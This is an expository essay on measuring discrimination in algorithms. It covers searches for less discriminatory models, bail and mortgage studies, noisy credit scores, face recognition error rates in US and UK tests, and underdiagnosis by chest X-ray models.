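People who disagree about what caused a disparity, or about what a fair world would look like, can still agree to look for another model that predicts as well with a smaller disparity. If one exists, the original disparity was larger than the task required, whatever its cause. Researchers call such a model a less discriminatory algorithm, after the "less discriminatory alternative" in American discrimination law.

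*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a less discriminatory algorithm almost always exists. Developers can usually build many models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people, which researchers call model multiplicity. Some of those models will select people from different groups at more similar rates than other models do.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, calculate how much a model's disparity between groups can be reduced at a given level of usefulness. Suppose the counts in the invented court's table described loans. Each group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 400 in A and 300 in B would repay. The lender approves 500 in A and 250 in B. In the simplest case, Laufer and colleagues measure a model's usefulness as the share of good borrowers it approves minus the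 share of bad borrowers it approves. The lender approves 450 of the 700 good borrowers and 300 of the 1,300 bad ones, so the model's usefulness is 64% − 23% = 41%.

A perfect model would score 100% and approve 40% of A and 30% of B. Equalizing those rates with the smallest loss in score means approving another 100 people in B who won't repay, which lowers the score by 100/1,300, or about 8 points. A model with no gap could score as high as 92%. Since the lender's model scores only 41%, the difference in base rates doesn't force the lender to choose between usefulness and equal approval rates. A lender could cite that conflict as a defence only if its model were close to perfect.

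This shows that a better set of decisions exists, but making them would require knowing who will repay. Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding the least discriminatory algorithm is computationally intractable in general, even for a firm with full information about the population, though such a firm could efficiently find one that comes very close.

An alternative to a lender's model should be one that people can reasonably expect to perform well on future applicants. A rule that approved exactly the good borrowers in the lender's old data and everybody in its new data would have perfect accuracy on the first set and no gap in approval rates between groups on the second, but it would be useless. This requirement favours comparing models of the same type, since a complicated model may seem better only because it matches quirks in old records.

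The simplest way to search is to train the same type of model repeatedly, with a different random sample of the data or starting point each time. Laufer and colleagues did this on the Adult records, predicting who earned more than $50,000. They trained 100 models, picked the one with the smallest gap, and compared it with the average of all 100 on fresh data.

| Type of model | Change in gap between groups | Change in usefulness |
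|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | −4.5 points | −1.1 points (could be chance) |
| Logistic regression | −1.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Random forest, resampled data | −1.0 points | +1.2 points |
| Random forest, new random start | −0.6 points | +1.3 points |

The search reduced the gap every time, and with random forests it did so without any loss in performance, but the reductions were mostly small. On a much smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was tiny to begin with, no reduction was statistically significant. The model that looked best during the search was often not the best on new data. For random forests on the Adult records, it was the best only 30% to 37% of the time. A firm may therefore have searched honestly even if it rejected a model that later proved to have a smaller gap.

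Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, found more variation than the results above. They trained thousands of models on American income, employment and mortgage data. The gap often differed by about 20 percentage points between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually differed by less than five. A firm searching for an alternative starts from an ordinary model rather than the worst one, so it could probably reduce the gap by less than this. Each model also learned from at most 3,000 people. Lenders may have millions of records, and Hays and colleagues expect models trained on that much data to differ less.

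They also address the complaint that a search could go on forever. A firm decides what it costs to train one more model (*c*) and how much it values a given reduction in the gap (*b*). It should continue as long as

expected reduction in the gap from one more model > *c* / *b*

The firm can't know the expected reduction, so Hays and colleagues devised a method that uses the models trained so far to calculate an upper limit that is correct with high probability. Once that limit falls below *c*/*b*, the firm can stop training and show its calculation to a court. In their data, the benefit of another model fell to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models, and each model cost about $0.00004 to train. The method usually ran for tens of models longer than necessary. It covers only repeated training. A firm might find further reductions by changing the inputs or, as *Selecting for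 Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends, by first comparing different types of model.

Most lenders do less than this. According to Black and colleagues, the usual method is to remove one input at a time and retrain. A few firms build thousands of candidate models and choose the one with the smallest disparity among those within 1% or 2% of the best performance. Others accept almost no loss. One interviewee described model builders who would refuse an alternative that scored 0.49 on a performance measure when the original scored 0.50. The same interviewee asked why a firm that lets a model get 2.5% or 5% worse over time before retraining it can't accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. Many firms also withhold demographic data from model builders because they fear that using it would break the law. One interviewee said that builders were told to change a model but weren't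 allowed to see the analysis that had found the problem.

Selective labels also prevent anyone from directly checking the accuracy of an alternative model that approves people the lender rejected. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, consider every possible set of missing outcomes. Sometimes the lender's model can be improved whatever those outcomes would have been, and they can then construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and has no larger gap in approval rates. In other cases, a firm answer requires a further assumption, such as that rejected applicants would have repaid as often as approved applicants with the same recorded characteristics. That assumption is doubtful if loan officers also relied on information they didn't record.

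If a search finds an equally accurate model with a smaller gap, that is good evidence that part of the gap came from how the original model was built. If it finds none, the designers' choice of outcome may still have caused the gap, because the search measures accuracy by how well each model predicts that outcome. In the hospital study, a search that required equal accuracy in predicting cost would probably have rejected the model trained on illness, which was worse at finding expensive patients but selected far more Black patients for help.

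## Evidence from bail and mortgage decisions

Selective labels are a problem in both bail and mortgage lending. Defendants can miss a court date or commit a new offence before trial only if a judge releases them, and applicants can default on a mortgage only if a lender grants one. Public mortgage records also omit some of the information that lenders used.

Missing outcomes can distort both a model and a test of it. Suppose judges tend to release defendants whose families come to court and detain those who come alone, and the files don't mention families. A model trained on released defendants will underestimate the risk of defendants who came alone but have the same kind of file. If judges give family attendance more weight when the defendant is Black, the size of the error will differ by race. An auditor who checks the model against the same released defendants won't detect the error.

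### Recovering the missing outcomes in bail

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) estimated the missing outcomes for New York City in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*. They used 595,186 cases from November 2008 to November 2013, involving 367,434 Black or white defendants and 268 judges. The judges released 77% of white defendants and 70% of Black defendants. Among those released, 27% of white defendants and 33% of Black defendants missed a court date or were arrested again, which the researchers call misconduct.

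The researchers built their own algorithm, which no court used. It combines many small decision trees, each trained to improve predictions for the cases that earlier trees predicted worst. Its 38 inputs cover criminal history, the current charge and characteristics such as age, but not race, ethnicity or sex. The researchers set its risk threshold so that it recommended release for 73% of defendants, the share that the judges released. They then tested whether it treated Black and white defendants alike if they had the same misconduct potential, meaning that both would commit misconduct if released or neither would.

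The method relies on some judges being more lenient than others. New York assigned judges to shifts by rota, so people arrested at the same time and place were assigned a judge almost at random. Suppose a judge who releases 60% of defendants sees misconduct in 22% of those released, one who releases 70% sees it in 25%, and one who releases 80% sees it in 28%. The rate rises because more lenient judges also release riskier people. Extending the line to a judge who releases everyone gives 34%, an estimate of the misconduct rate for all defendants, including those judges actually detained.

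Arnold and colleagues did this separately for each race, and estimated that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released. Using the same method, they estimated that 22.6% of white defendants and 21.3% of Black defendants would be released by the algorithm and then commit misconduct. Dividing the second figure for each race by the first gives the rate at which the algorithm recommends release for people who would commit misconduct. The other rows below the first also come from arithmetic on the paper's estimates.

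| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released | 35% | 44% |
| Recommended for release | 78% | 68% |
| Recommended for release, among those who would commit misconduct | 65% | 49% |
| Recommended for release, among those who would not | 85% | 83% |
| Would commit misconduct, among those recommended for release | 29% | 31% |
| Would commit misconduct, among those recommended for detention | 56% | 70% |

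To get one number, the researchers average the gaps in the third and fourth rows, weighting them by how common each kind of defendant is. If *m* is the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct, about 39%, then

discrimination = *m* × (gap among those who would) + (1 − *m*) × (gap among those who would not)

The result is 7.9 percentage points, about three-quarters of the 10.4-point gap in the algorithm's recommendations. A simpler model, inspired by a widely used bail tool, had a gap of 9.1 points, and 6.7 points of that gap remained between defendants with the same potential.

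These estimates assume that judges are assigned effectively at random, and the researchers found little sign that lenient judges saw different kinds of defendants. The estimates also assume that the trend among real judges continues up to a release rate of 100%. Three ways of extending that trend gave misconduct rates for Black defendants from 39% to 44%, but the discrimination estimate varied only from 7.9 to 8.6 points. The method allows judges to disagree about who is riskiest, but it treats all releases alike. In fact, 14% of released defendants had posted bail, which gave them a financial reason to return to court. Most of the recorded misconduct involved an arrest, so the method can fill in missing outcomes but doesn't correct errors in how the police make arrests.

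When the researchers used data on released defendants alone, their estimate was only 1.2 points lower. Missing outcomes therefore did not cause the disparity, at least for this algorithm and city.

It is less clear whether the 7.9-point disparity shows a biased model. Most of it is among people who would commit misconduct, because the algorithm would release a much larger share of the white defendants in that group than of the Black defendants. Among people who would not commit misconduct, the gap is about two points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero at this release rate. Critics of COMPAS emphasized that harmless Black defendants were detained at a much higher rate, and that harm is almost absent here.

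The measure is also a weighted average of gaps in error rates, so the inframarginality objection applies. An accurate score with a single threshold could produce a similar figure when base rates differ by nine points. Arnold and colleagues say that their measure includes accurate inferences about risk as well as prejudice. If anything, the last two rows of the table suggest that the algorithm wasn't too harsh on Black defendants, since the Black defendants it would detain were riskier than the white ones (though the estimates for detained people are imprecise). People who accept all these numbers can still disagree about whether they show discrimination. It depends on whether they think people with the same potential should have the same chance of release, or that a court can act only on what it knows at the hearing.

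A later paper makes the original algorithm harder to defend. In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) trace the disparity to inputs that differ systematically between people with the same potential for misconduct. They measured those differences in the New York data and removed them. The new algorithms eliminated the disparity and predicted misconduct more accurately. The researchers attribute the gain in accuracy to their correction for missing outcomes, so the result doesn't prove that removing a disparity involves no loss of accuracy. But it does show that a court could have had a more accurate algorithm without the disparity.

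Judges' decisions produce racial disparities too. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) applied a similar method to the New York judges and attributed two-thirds of the racial gap in release rates to different treatment of defendants with the same potential for pretrial misconduct. They found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination, the use of race to predict risk. The raw gap in the judges' release rates was about seven percentage points, compared with ten for the algorithm at the same overall release rate.

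A court could also use an algorithm to detain fewer people. Kleinberg and colleagues report that judges give too much weight to the seriousness of the current charge and too little to a defendant's record. They calculate that following an algorithm's recommendations could cut the jail population by 42% without increasing missed court dates. Black defendants made up 59% of detainees in Arnold and colleagues' sample, so a cut of that size would probably spare more Black defendants than white ones, even if detention rates remained unequal.

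### Two studies of mortgage denials

For decades, reporters and researchers have found that American lenders turn down Black applicants more often than white ones, and lenders have replied that the public data omit what they knew about applicants' finances. In 2019 the government began to publish two of the missing items, the share of an applicant's income that goes to debt payments and the size of the loan relative to the home's value.

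*How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021) describes how the newsroom The Markup used the new data. The reporters started with more than 17 million records from 2019 and kept about 2.4 million applications for conventional home-purchase mortgages, which the government does not insure. They ran a logistic regression with 17 variables, including race, income, debt, property value and the type of lender. The Markup reported that lenders were 1.8 times as likely to deny a Black applicant as a similar white applicant. The figure was 1.7 for Native American applicants, 1.5 for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 1.4 for Latino applicants.

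These figures are ratios of odds, not of denial rates. If lenders deny 8% of some group of white applicants, an odds ratio of 1.8 implies that they deny 13.5% of similar Black applicants, which is 1.7 times the rate. The two ratios are close here, but they can differ greatly. The Markup also wrote that applicants with the heaviest debts were nearly 46 times as likely to be denied as those with healthy finances. If lenders denied 5% of the financially healthy group, 46 times that rate would be an impossible 230%, while the odds ratio implies a denial rate of about 71%.

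Some of the evidence came from comparing approval rates directly, without a regression. Lenders approved about 80% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants in each of the three lower categories of debt. In those categories, Black applicants who earned more than $100,000 also had a lower approval rate than white applicants who earned less than that. The disparities varied by place and lender. For example, the odds ratio for Black applicants was 2.5 in Chicago and 1.6 around New York.

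The reporters could not control for credit scores, which the government collects but withholds from the public to protect privacy. According to Martinez, the median score of Black applicants for the most common kind of conventional loan was 724, about 35 points below that of white applicants. When lenders gave reasons for a denial, they cited credit history for 33% of the Black applicants they denied and 21% of the white ones. The Mortgage Bankers Association replied that regulators had said such data alone can't be used to assess fair lending. That is a fair objection to treating 1.8 as a measure of discrimination, but it doesn't show that credit scores explain the gap. Martinez notes that a federal agency with access to the scores still found higher denial rates for people of colour.

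In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Federal Reserve economists Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) used confidential data on nearly nine million mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019, including refinancing and government-backed loans. The data included each applicant's credit score and the recommendation of the lender's automated underwriting system. Government-related mortgage programmes run these systems, which estimate an applicant's risk without using race or neighbourhood. Lenders can overrule the recommendations and often apply stricter rules of their own.

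Lenders denied 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants. The table shows how the gaps, in percentage points, changed as the researchers added information.

| Denial rate compared with white applicants | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | +9.1 | +2.9 | +1.2 |
| Same automated recommendation | +4.3 | +1.9 | +2.1 |
| Same recommendation, credit score, debts, income, lender and other details | +2.0 | +0.9 | +1.4 |

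The added information accounts for more than three-quarters of the gap between Black and white applicants. The researchers could explain little of the gap using only the items that were public before 2018. Munnell and colleagues, in a similar study of lending in the early 1990s, found an unexplained gap of about eight percentage points for Black and Hispanic applicants. Bhutta and colleagues attribute most of the decline in the unexplained gap since then to better compliance with the law.

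The two modern studies conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different loans and both find a gap after controls. If lenders deny 8% of white applicants, The Markup's odds ratio implies a gap of 5.5 points, while Bhutta and colleagues find a gap of two. A two-point gap still means that a Black applicant is 25% more likely to be denied. However, the larger dataset makes it hard to argue that most of the nine-point gap comes from lenders treating people with the same file differently.

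Bhutta and colleagues think that even two points overstates such treatment, because the lenders had information that the researchers lacked, such as an applicant's cash reserves. They tested this with the automated systems, which can't respond to race. Among applicants who looked identical in the data, the systems were still 1.5 points more likely to recommend against a Black applicant than a white one, so Black applicants must have looked riskier on something missing from the data. For Hispanic and Asian applicants the same difference was close to zero, although lenders still denied them more often. Missing information of the kind these systems use is therefore a good explanation for part of the Black–white gap, but a poor one for the gaps between white applicants and Hispanic or Asian applicants.

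The economists also measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was, based on how often it denied white applicants with similar files. The unexplained gap for Black applicants averaged 3.8 points among the strictest third of lenders and 0.7 points among the most lenient third. Among lenders of government-backed loans, the stricter ones also had fewer late payments. This pattern fits the idea that strict lenders apply demanding rules to everyone and that minority applicants fail to meet them more often.

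The result is also consistent with discrimination. If every lender refused Black applicants 25% more often than similar white applicants, the gap would be one percentage point at a lender that refused 4% of white applicants and four points at one that refused 16%. The test supports the researchers' conclusion that hidden risk explains some of the remaining gap, but it can't show how much.

Other tests gave mixed results. For Black applicants, the gap was about twice as large at lenders that work mainly online, where one would expect it to be smaller if loan officers' prejudice were the cause. By contrast, *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), reports that from 2009 to 2015 in-person lenders rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no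 difference.

Bhutta and colleagues also found that lenders often attributed the extra denials to incomplete applications or information they couldn't verify. In a survey of people who got mortgages, Black borrowers were more likely to report delays that forced them to redo paperwork. Perhaps some lenders give minority applicants less help, which would be unequal treatment even if the final decision were based only on what was in the file. Bhutta and colleagues reached the same overall conclusion in the version published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2025, and again estimated the unexplained gaps at one to two points.

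The study tests whether lenders treat applicants with the same automated recommendation and credit score differently, not whether the recommendation and score are fair. The systems recommended against 14% of Black applicants and 5% of white ones, so most of the disparity was present before lenders overruled any recommendations. In its entry for the Online Journalism Awards, The Markup objected that lenders were relying on a credit-scoring model built with data from the 1990s, which rewards people for having had traditional kinds of credit. It added that nobody outside Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy about half of American mortgages, knows exactly how their systems weigh each factor.

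### Noisier scores for some applicants

A credit score can put a group at a disadvantage even if the group's scores aren't too low on average. Suppose that in each of two groups, half the applicants have a 5% chance of default and half have a 25% chance. A lender accepts anyone whose estimated risk is below 10%. The score labels each applicant safe or risky, and is right for 90% of group A but only 70% of group B, whose credit files contain less information.

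An applicant from A who is labelled safe has a 7% risk of default (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25%), so the lender accepts her. An applicant from B with the same label but a thinner file has an 11% risk, so the lender refuses her. The lender therefore accepts half of A and nobody from B, although the two groups are equally likely to repay. This doesn't require prejudice. The lender doesn't even have to know which group an applicant belongs to, because it can see how thin the file is.

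Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found this kind of difference in the US credit reports of 50 million people. They judged the risk of rejected applicants by whether they defaulted on other debts, such as a car loan or credit card. Among people who did get a mortgage, default on other debts predicted mortgage default well.

Accuracy here means how well a common credit score ranks people who default below people who don't. It was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for applicants in the poorest quarter than for the rest. A second method, which used periods when banks lent more freely ahead of a regulator's inspection, also showed noisier scores for both groups. The random error in minority applicants' scores was about 2.2 times as large as in other applicants' scores.

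Blattner and Nelson tested whether the gap in accuracy comes from the scoring model, which learns mostly from white and better-off borrowers and can't use race. They trained their own models on hundreds of thousands of applications. Neither a separate model for each group nor extra weight for the smaller groups reduced the gap by much. About half of it came from the contents of the credit files, including short histories, past defaults and a narrow range of loans. The rest was mostly among people with no recorded default. It may come from lenders that don't report missed payments, or from incomes and expenses that are harder to predict.

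Here the fault is in the information rather than the model, so someone who audits only the model could miss it. Blattner and Nelson's simulations also show that noise alone can make a score look miscalibrated between groups whose true risks differ, even when the noise doesn't systematically overstate or understate anyone's risk. If people with equal scores default at different rates depending on their group, an auditor can't conclude from this that someone slanted the score.

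They estimate that making credit scores equally precise for everyone would reduce the gaps in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people whose true risk already justified a loan. These estimates come from an economic model of lenders' behaviour rather than an experiment, and the researchers had to infer who belonged to a minority from names and addresses. The imprecision can also sustain itself, because people who are refused credit have less credit history for later scores to draw on.

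### What controlling for credit history removes

If lenders deny one group more often because its members are less likely to repay, credit history is a confounder, and a researcher who ignores it will blame lenders for a difference they didn't create. But if earlier discrimination damaged the group's credit histories, controlling for them removes part of what the researcher may be looking for. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025), in *Systemic Discrimination*, offer a way to keep these questions apart. Direct discrimination is a difference in treatment between people who look the same apart from their group. Total discrimination is a difference in treatment between people who are equally qualified, whether or not they look the same. Systemic discrimination is the rest:

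total discrimination = direct discrimination + systemic discrimination

In a 2022 draft, Bohren and colleagues describe an employer who applies the same rule on criminal records to everyone. If the police discriminate, equally qualified Black and white applicants will have different records, and the employer will hire them at different rates without any direct discrimination. According to *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), the economists think a researcher should conclude from one such case that "there is no direct discrimination by the hiring manager", rather than that there is no discrimination at all.

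The two measures can differ widely, as they do for the lender with the noisy score. A researcher who controls for everything the lender saw (the label and the thickness of the file) will find no gap between A and B. But the lender accepts 90% of the safe applicants and 10% of the risky applicants in A, and no one in B. The average gap between people with the same true risk is 50 percentage points, all of it systemic.

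The bail and mortgage studies measure different kinds of discrimination. Arnold and colleagues compare defendants with the same misconduct potential, so their 7.9-point gap estimates total discrimination. Bhutta and colleagues compare applicants with the same file, so their two-point gap estimates direct discrimination. If someone applied the mortgage test to the bail algorithm and controlled for all 38 inputs, the gap would be exactly zero, because the algorithm doesn't use race. The smaller mortgage gap therefore isn't evidence that mortgage lending is fairer than bail. Bhutta and colleagues write that the differences in risk they control for may come partly from discrimination in the labour market or the lasting effects of past injustice.

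Earlier discrimination can account for a large part of a gap. *Treatment effects without multicollinearity?* (2024) applies the same division to earnings and estimates total discrimination against Black workers at $3,740 a year, of which $2,230 is direct. A researcher who looked only at the direct part would miss about 40% of the total. The direct part may again include the effects of factors the analysis leaves out.

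Experiments avoid some of that difficulty. In one by Bohren and colleagues, employers discriminated more against inexperienced Black workers, and experience was very valuable in later rounds of hiring. A small early disadvantage could therefore grow, even if later employers treated identical résumés alike. In another, differences in how recommendation letters described men and women led to unequal hiring in science and engineering.

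To make this division, someone still has to decide what "equally qualified" means and when to measure it. Bohren and colleagues distinguish discrimination that distorts the signals of a person's skill from discrimination that denies the person a chance to develop it. Suppose two people were equally able at 18, but one earned less because employers discriminated against him, and he is now more likely to default. If qualification means the present chance of repayment, a lender who refuses him treats him no worse than anyone equally qualified. If it means ability at 18, the refusal is part of systemic discrimination. The case is different when a reliable borrower looks risky because his credit file is thin, since the lender then refuses someone who would have repaid.

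The answer affects what a remedy can achieve. Bhutta and colleagues expect stricter enforcement against lenders to do little to narrow the remaining gap, and suggest improving applicants' finances or the quality of credit data. Blattner and Nelson's results support improving the data, which would help lenders find reliable borrowers whom they now reject. But it would not help applicants whose low earnings make them a real credit risk, and might make lenders more likely to reject them.

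## Evidence from face recognition and medical images

Someone testing face recognition software can know for certain whether two photographs show the same person, while a bank can't know whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The correct answer for a pair of photographs also doesn't depend on whom the police arrest or who has had the chance to build a credit history. So if the software makes more mistakes with one group's faces, it is harder to argue that its results are accurate and only differ from what observers expected.

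### Two kinds of error and one threshold

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers describing the face, then compares two lists to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold chosen by the system's owner, the software reports a match. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that reach the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that fall short of it. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate.

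A single threshold can produce very unequal false match rates if the software tends to give pairs of strangers in one group slightly higher scores. Suppose the scores for pairs of strangers follow a bell curve with an average of 0 in group A and 0.5 in group B, and a standard deviation of 1 in both. At a threshold of 2, the false match rate is 2.3% in A and 6.7% in B, about three times as high. At a threshold of 4, the rates are 1 in 32,000 and 1 in 4,300, so B's rate is about seven times A's. A stricter threshold makes false matches much rarer in both groups but increases the ratio between their rates.

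### From Gender Shades to the latest American tests

The best-known early test was of a related task, guessing a person's sex from a photograph. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru ran 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test about a year later, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%, and the other two companies' rates had fallen too. The photographs were the same, so the improvement came from changes to the software.

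In 2019 NIST, the US standards agency, published a study of 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. They were generally highest for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. False non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* emphasizes that the differences were smaller in more accurate algorithms, and that database-search software from six suppliers had no detectable difference in false positives. The association represents companies that sell such products, but these results mean that large gaps are not inevitable.

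Some recent algorithms still have different error rates for different groups. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation by the NIST scientist who runs the tests, gives results for one algorithm applied to men aged 20 to 35, with the same threshold for every country. The false match rate was about 1 in 24,000 when both men were born in Poland and about 1 in 1,550 when both were born in Ghana, about 15 times as high. When one man was from Poland and the other from Ghana, the rate was 1 in a million or lower. A test that paired strangers at random from around the world would therefore greatly understate how often the software confuses people from the same region.

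### The British police database

British police use face recognition to search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million pictures taken of people in custody. An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, and the software returns a list of similar faces. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police and other agencies run about 25,000 searches a month, and officers must look for other evidence before acting on a result.

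The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the Cognitec software in use at the time. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody pictures, with equal numbers from six groups defined by ethnicity and sex. The database contained another picture of the volunteer in some searches but not in others, where any face that reached the match threshold was therefore a false match. The table shows how often each kind of search returned a face that reached the threshold.

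| Threshold | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right person found, all groups** | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| **False match, white men** | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| **False match, white women** | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| **False match, Asian men** | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| **False match, Asian women** | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
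| **False match, Black men** | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| **False match, Black women** | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false match rate for Black women is about 100 times that for white women. At 0.7 it is about five times as high, but the difference grows from 10 percentage points to 57. The lower threshold produces far more false matches for Black women, though it might seem fairer if one looked only at the ratio. At 0.9 there are no false matches, but the software fails to find 17% of the Black men in the database and only 1% of the Asian men.

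The person at risk from a false match is usually someone in the database who looks like the person in the submitted picture and may become a suspect. The laboratory estimated the demographic makeup of these people if the police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. Black women accounted for 1% of the arrests but would make up 9% of the false top matches at a threshold of 0.7. For Asian men the figures are 7% and 27%, and for white men 69% and 29%. The laboratory notes that the mix of people the police search for can affect these shares more than the algorithm's bias does.

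Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold for matches. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month. The fall doesn't show how many useful leads were lost, because the 56% included false matches. In the laboratory's test, even the strictest threshold kept 92% of true matches. Pictures from security cameras are often worse than those in the test and get lower scores, so the police probably lost more than 8% of true matches.

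The Home Office and the police refused to tell the reporters which threshold they now use. However, the Home Office writes that the police setting found the right person in over 99% of test searches where that person was in the database. In the laboratory's results, this happens only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower. The false match rate for Black women at those thresholds is at least about 10%, so it is hard to accept the Home Office's statement that the problem arises in "a limited set of circumstances".

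### Which part of the system is at fault

Unequal false match rates could still have a cause outside the software if faces in some groups are more alike. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes false matches mainly to anatomical similarity, and even very good algorithms falsely match identical twins. But how similar an algorithm rates two faces depends on which features it has learned to use. In the 2019 study, several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, the reverse of the usual pattern. East Asian faces can't be inherently harder to tell apart if some algorithms do it well.

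The British tests provide a more direct comparison because they used the same volunteers and almost the same database for both algorithms. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) covers the algorithm chosen to replace Cognitec's. The table compares the two algorithms at thresholds that give fairly similar overall false match rates.

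| False match rate | Cognitec, threshold 0.8 | Idemia, threshold 2212 |
|---|---|---|
| All volunteers | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| White | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Black | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |

(The two companies use different scales for their scores.) The remaining differences between groups in the second column are not statistically significant. The people and photographs didn't change, so most of the gap in the first column must come from the Cognitec algorithm. At any threshold from 3052 to 3981, Idemia's product found every volunteer who was in the database and made no false matches, so it doesn't have to make more mistakes with white people to narrow the gap.

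That perfect result probably won't carry over to police work. The laboratory found the range of thresholds from the scores of these same volunteers, whose pictures were mostly clear. The police database also holds about 100 times as many pictures, so an innocent person's face has many more chances to resemble a suspect's. If each comparison carried the same independent risk, a false match rate of 0.2% against 180,000 pictures would rise to about 19% against 19 million. The police database also contains a different mix of people, so the gaps between groups could be larger or smaller than in the test.

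NIST suggests that false match rates can differ because developers trained an algorithm on too few faces from some groups. The results from China fit this explanation, since developers there probably had more East Asian faces to train on. The explanation remains an inference, because companies rarely disclose their training data. Whatever the cause, the Home Office could have obtained better software sooner. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that newer versions from the same company do considerably better in NIST's demographic tests.

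Image quality affects false non-matches more than false matches. NIST gives two examples: poor lighting that leaves dark skin underexposed, and a fixed camera that photographs very tall or short people at an angle. A better camera or a more careful photographer could narrow the resulting gap between groups without changing the algorithm. Very poor images can also cause false matches. In Grother's examples, an image only 32 pixels wide gets a high similarity score with a picture of someone else.

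The threshold and the officers who check the results determine how many people these errors affect. In November 2026, police inspectors reported that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). They also found that officers had submitted blurred pictures and that some investigators didn't know they needed other evidence before acting on a match. Police documents from November 2025 recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people officers have questioned because of a false match.

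### Missed disease on chest X-rays

The correct answer is usually less certain for medical images than for faces. In the large collections that researchers use to train and test models, the labels usually come from software that scans radiologists' written reports for mentions of disease. Further tests can often establish whether a patient is ill, but these collections seldom include them.

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs in under-served patient populations*, trained neural networks on three public collections totalling about 700,000 chest X-rays. They counted a patient as underdiagnosed when a network predicted "no finding" but the patient's label listed a disease. In most of their comparisons, underdiagnosis was more common among women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20,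 and people on Medicaid, the public insurance for Americans with low incomes. These groups also tended to have fewer false alarms, so the researchers concluded that the networks were wrongly classifying them as healthy, rather than making more mistakes of every kind.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms* that errors in the labels, or differences between the groups of patients in the test data, could produce the same pattern. For instance, with one threshold for everyone, a group where disease is less common tends to have more missed cases and fewer false alarms, as group B did in the invented court.

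Label errors can make a network appear to miss more disease in one group even when it is equally accurate for both. Suppose two groups each contain 500 ill and 500 healthy patients. In both, a network misses 20% of the ill patients and correctly clears 90% of the healthy ones. In the second group only, the software that reads the reports wrongly labels 50 healthy patients as ill, perhaps by misreading "no evidence of pneumonia". The network clears 45 of them, and the researchers count these as missed cases. The measured rate of missed disease is then 20% in the first group and 145 out of 550, or 26%, in the second.

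Differences in the severity of patients' disease would have a similar effect. If a network misses 10% of severe cases and 40% of mild ones, it will miss 16% of all cases in a group where four in five are severe, and 25% in a group where half are. Label errors can also hide a real problem if radiologists overlook a disease in one group and the network learns to do the same.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, later resampled their test data so that racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease. The gaps in error rates shrank but did not disappear. So differences between the patients explained some of the original pattern, as the critics had argued, but not all of it. Resampling doesn't correct the labels, so it can't show how much of the remaining gap comes from the network.

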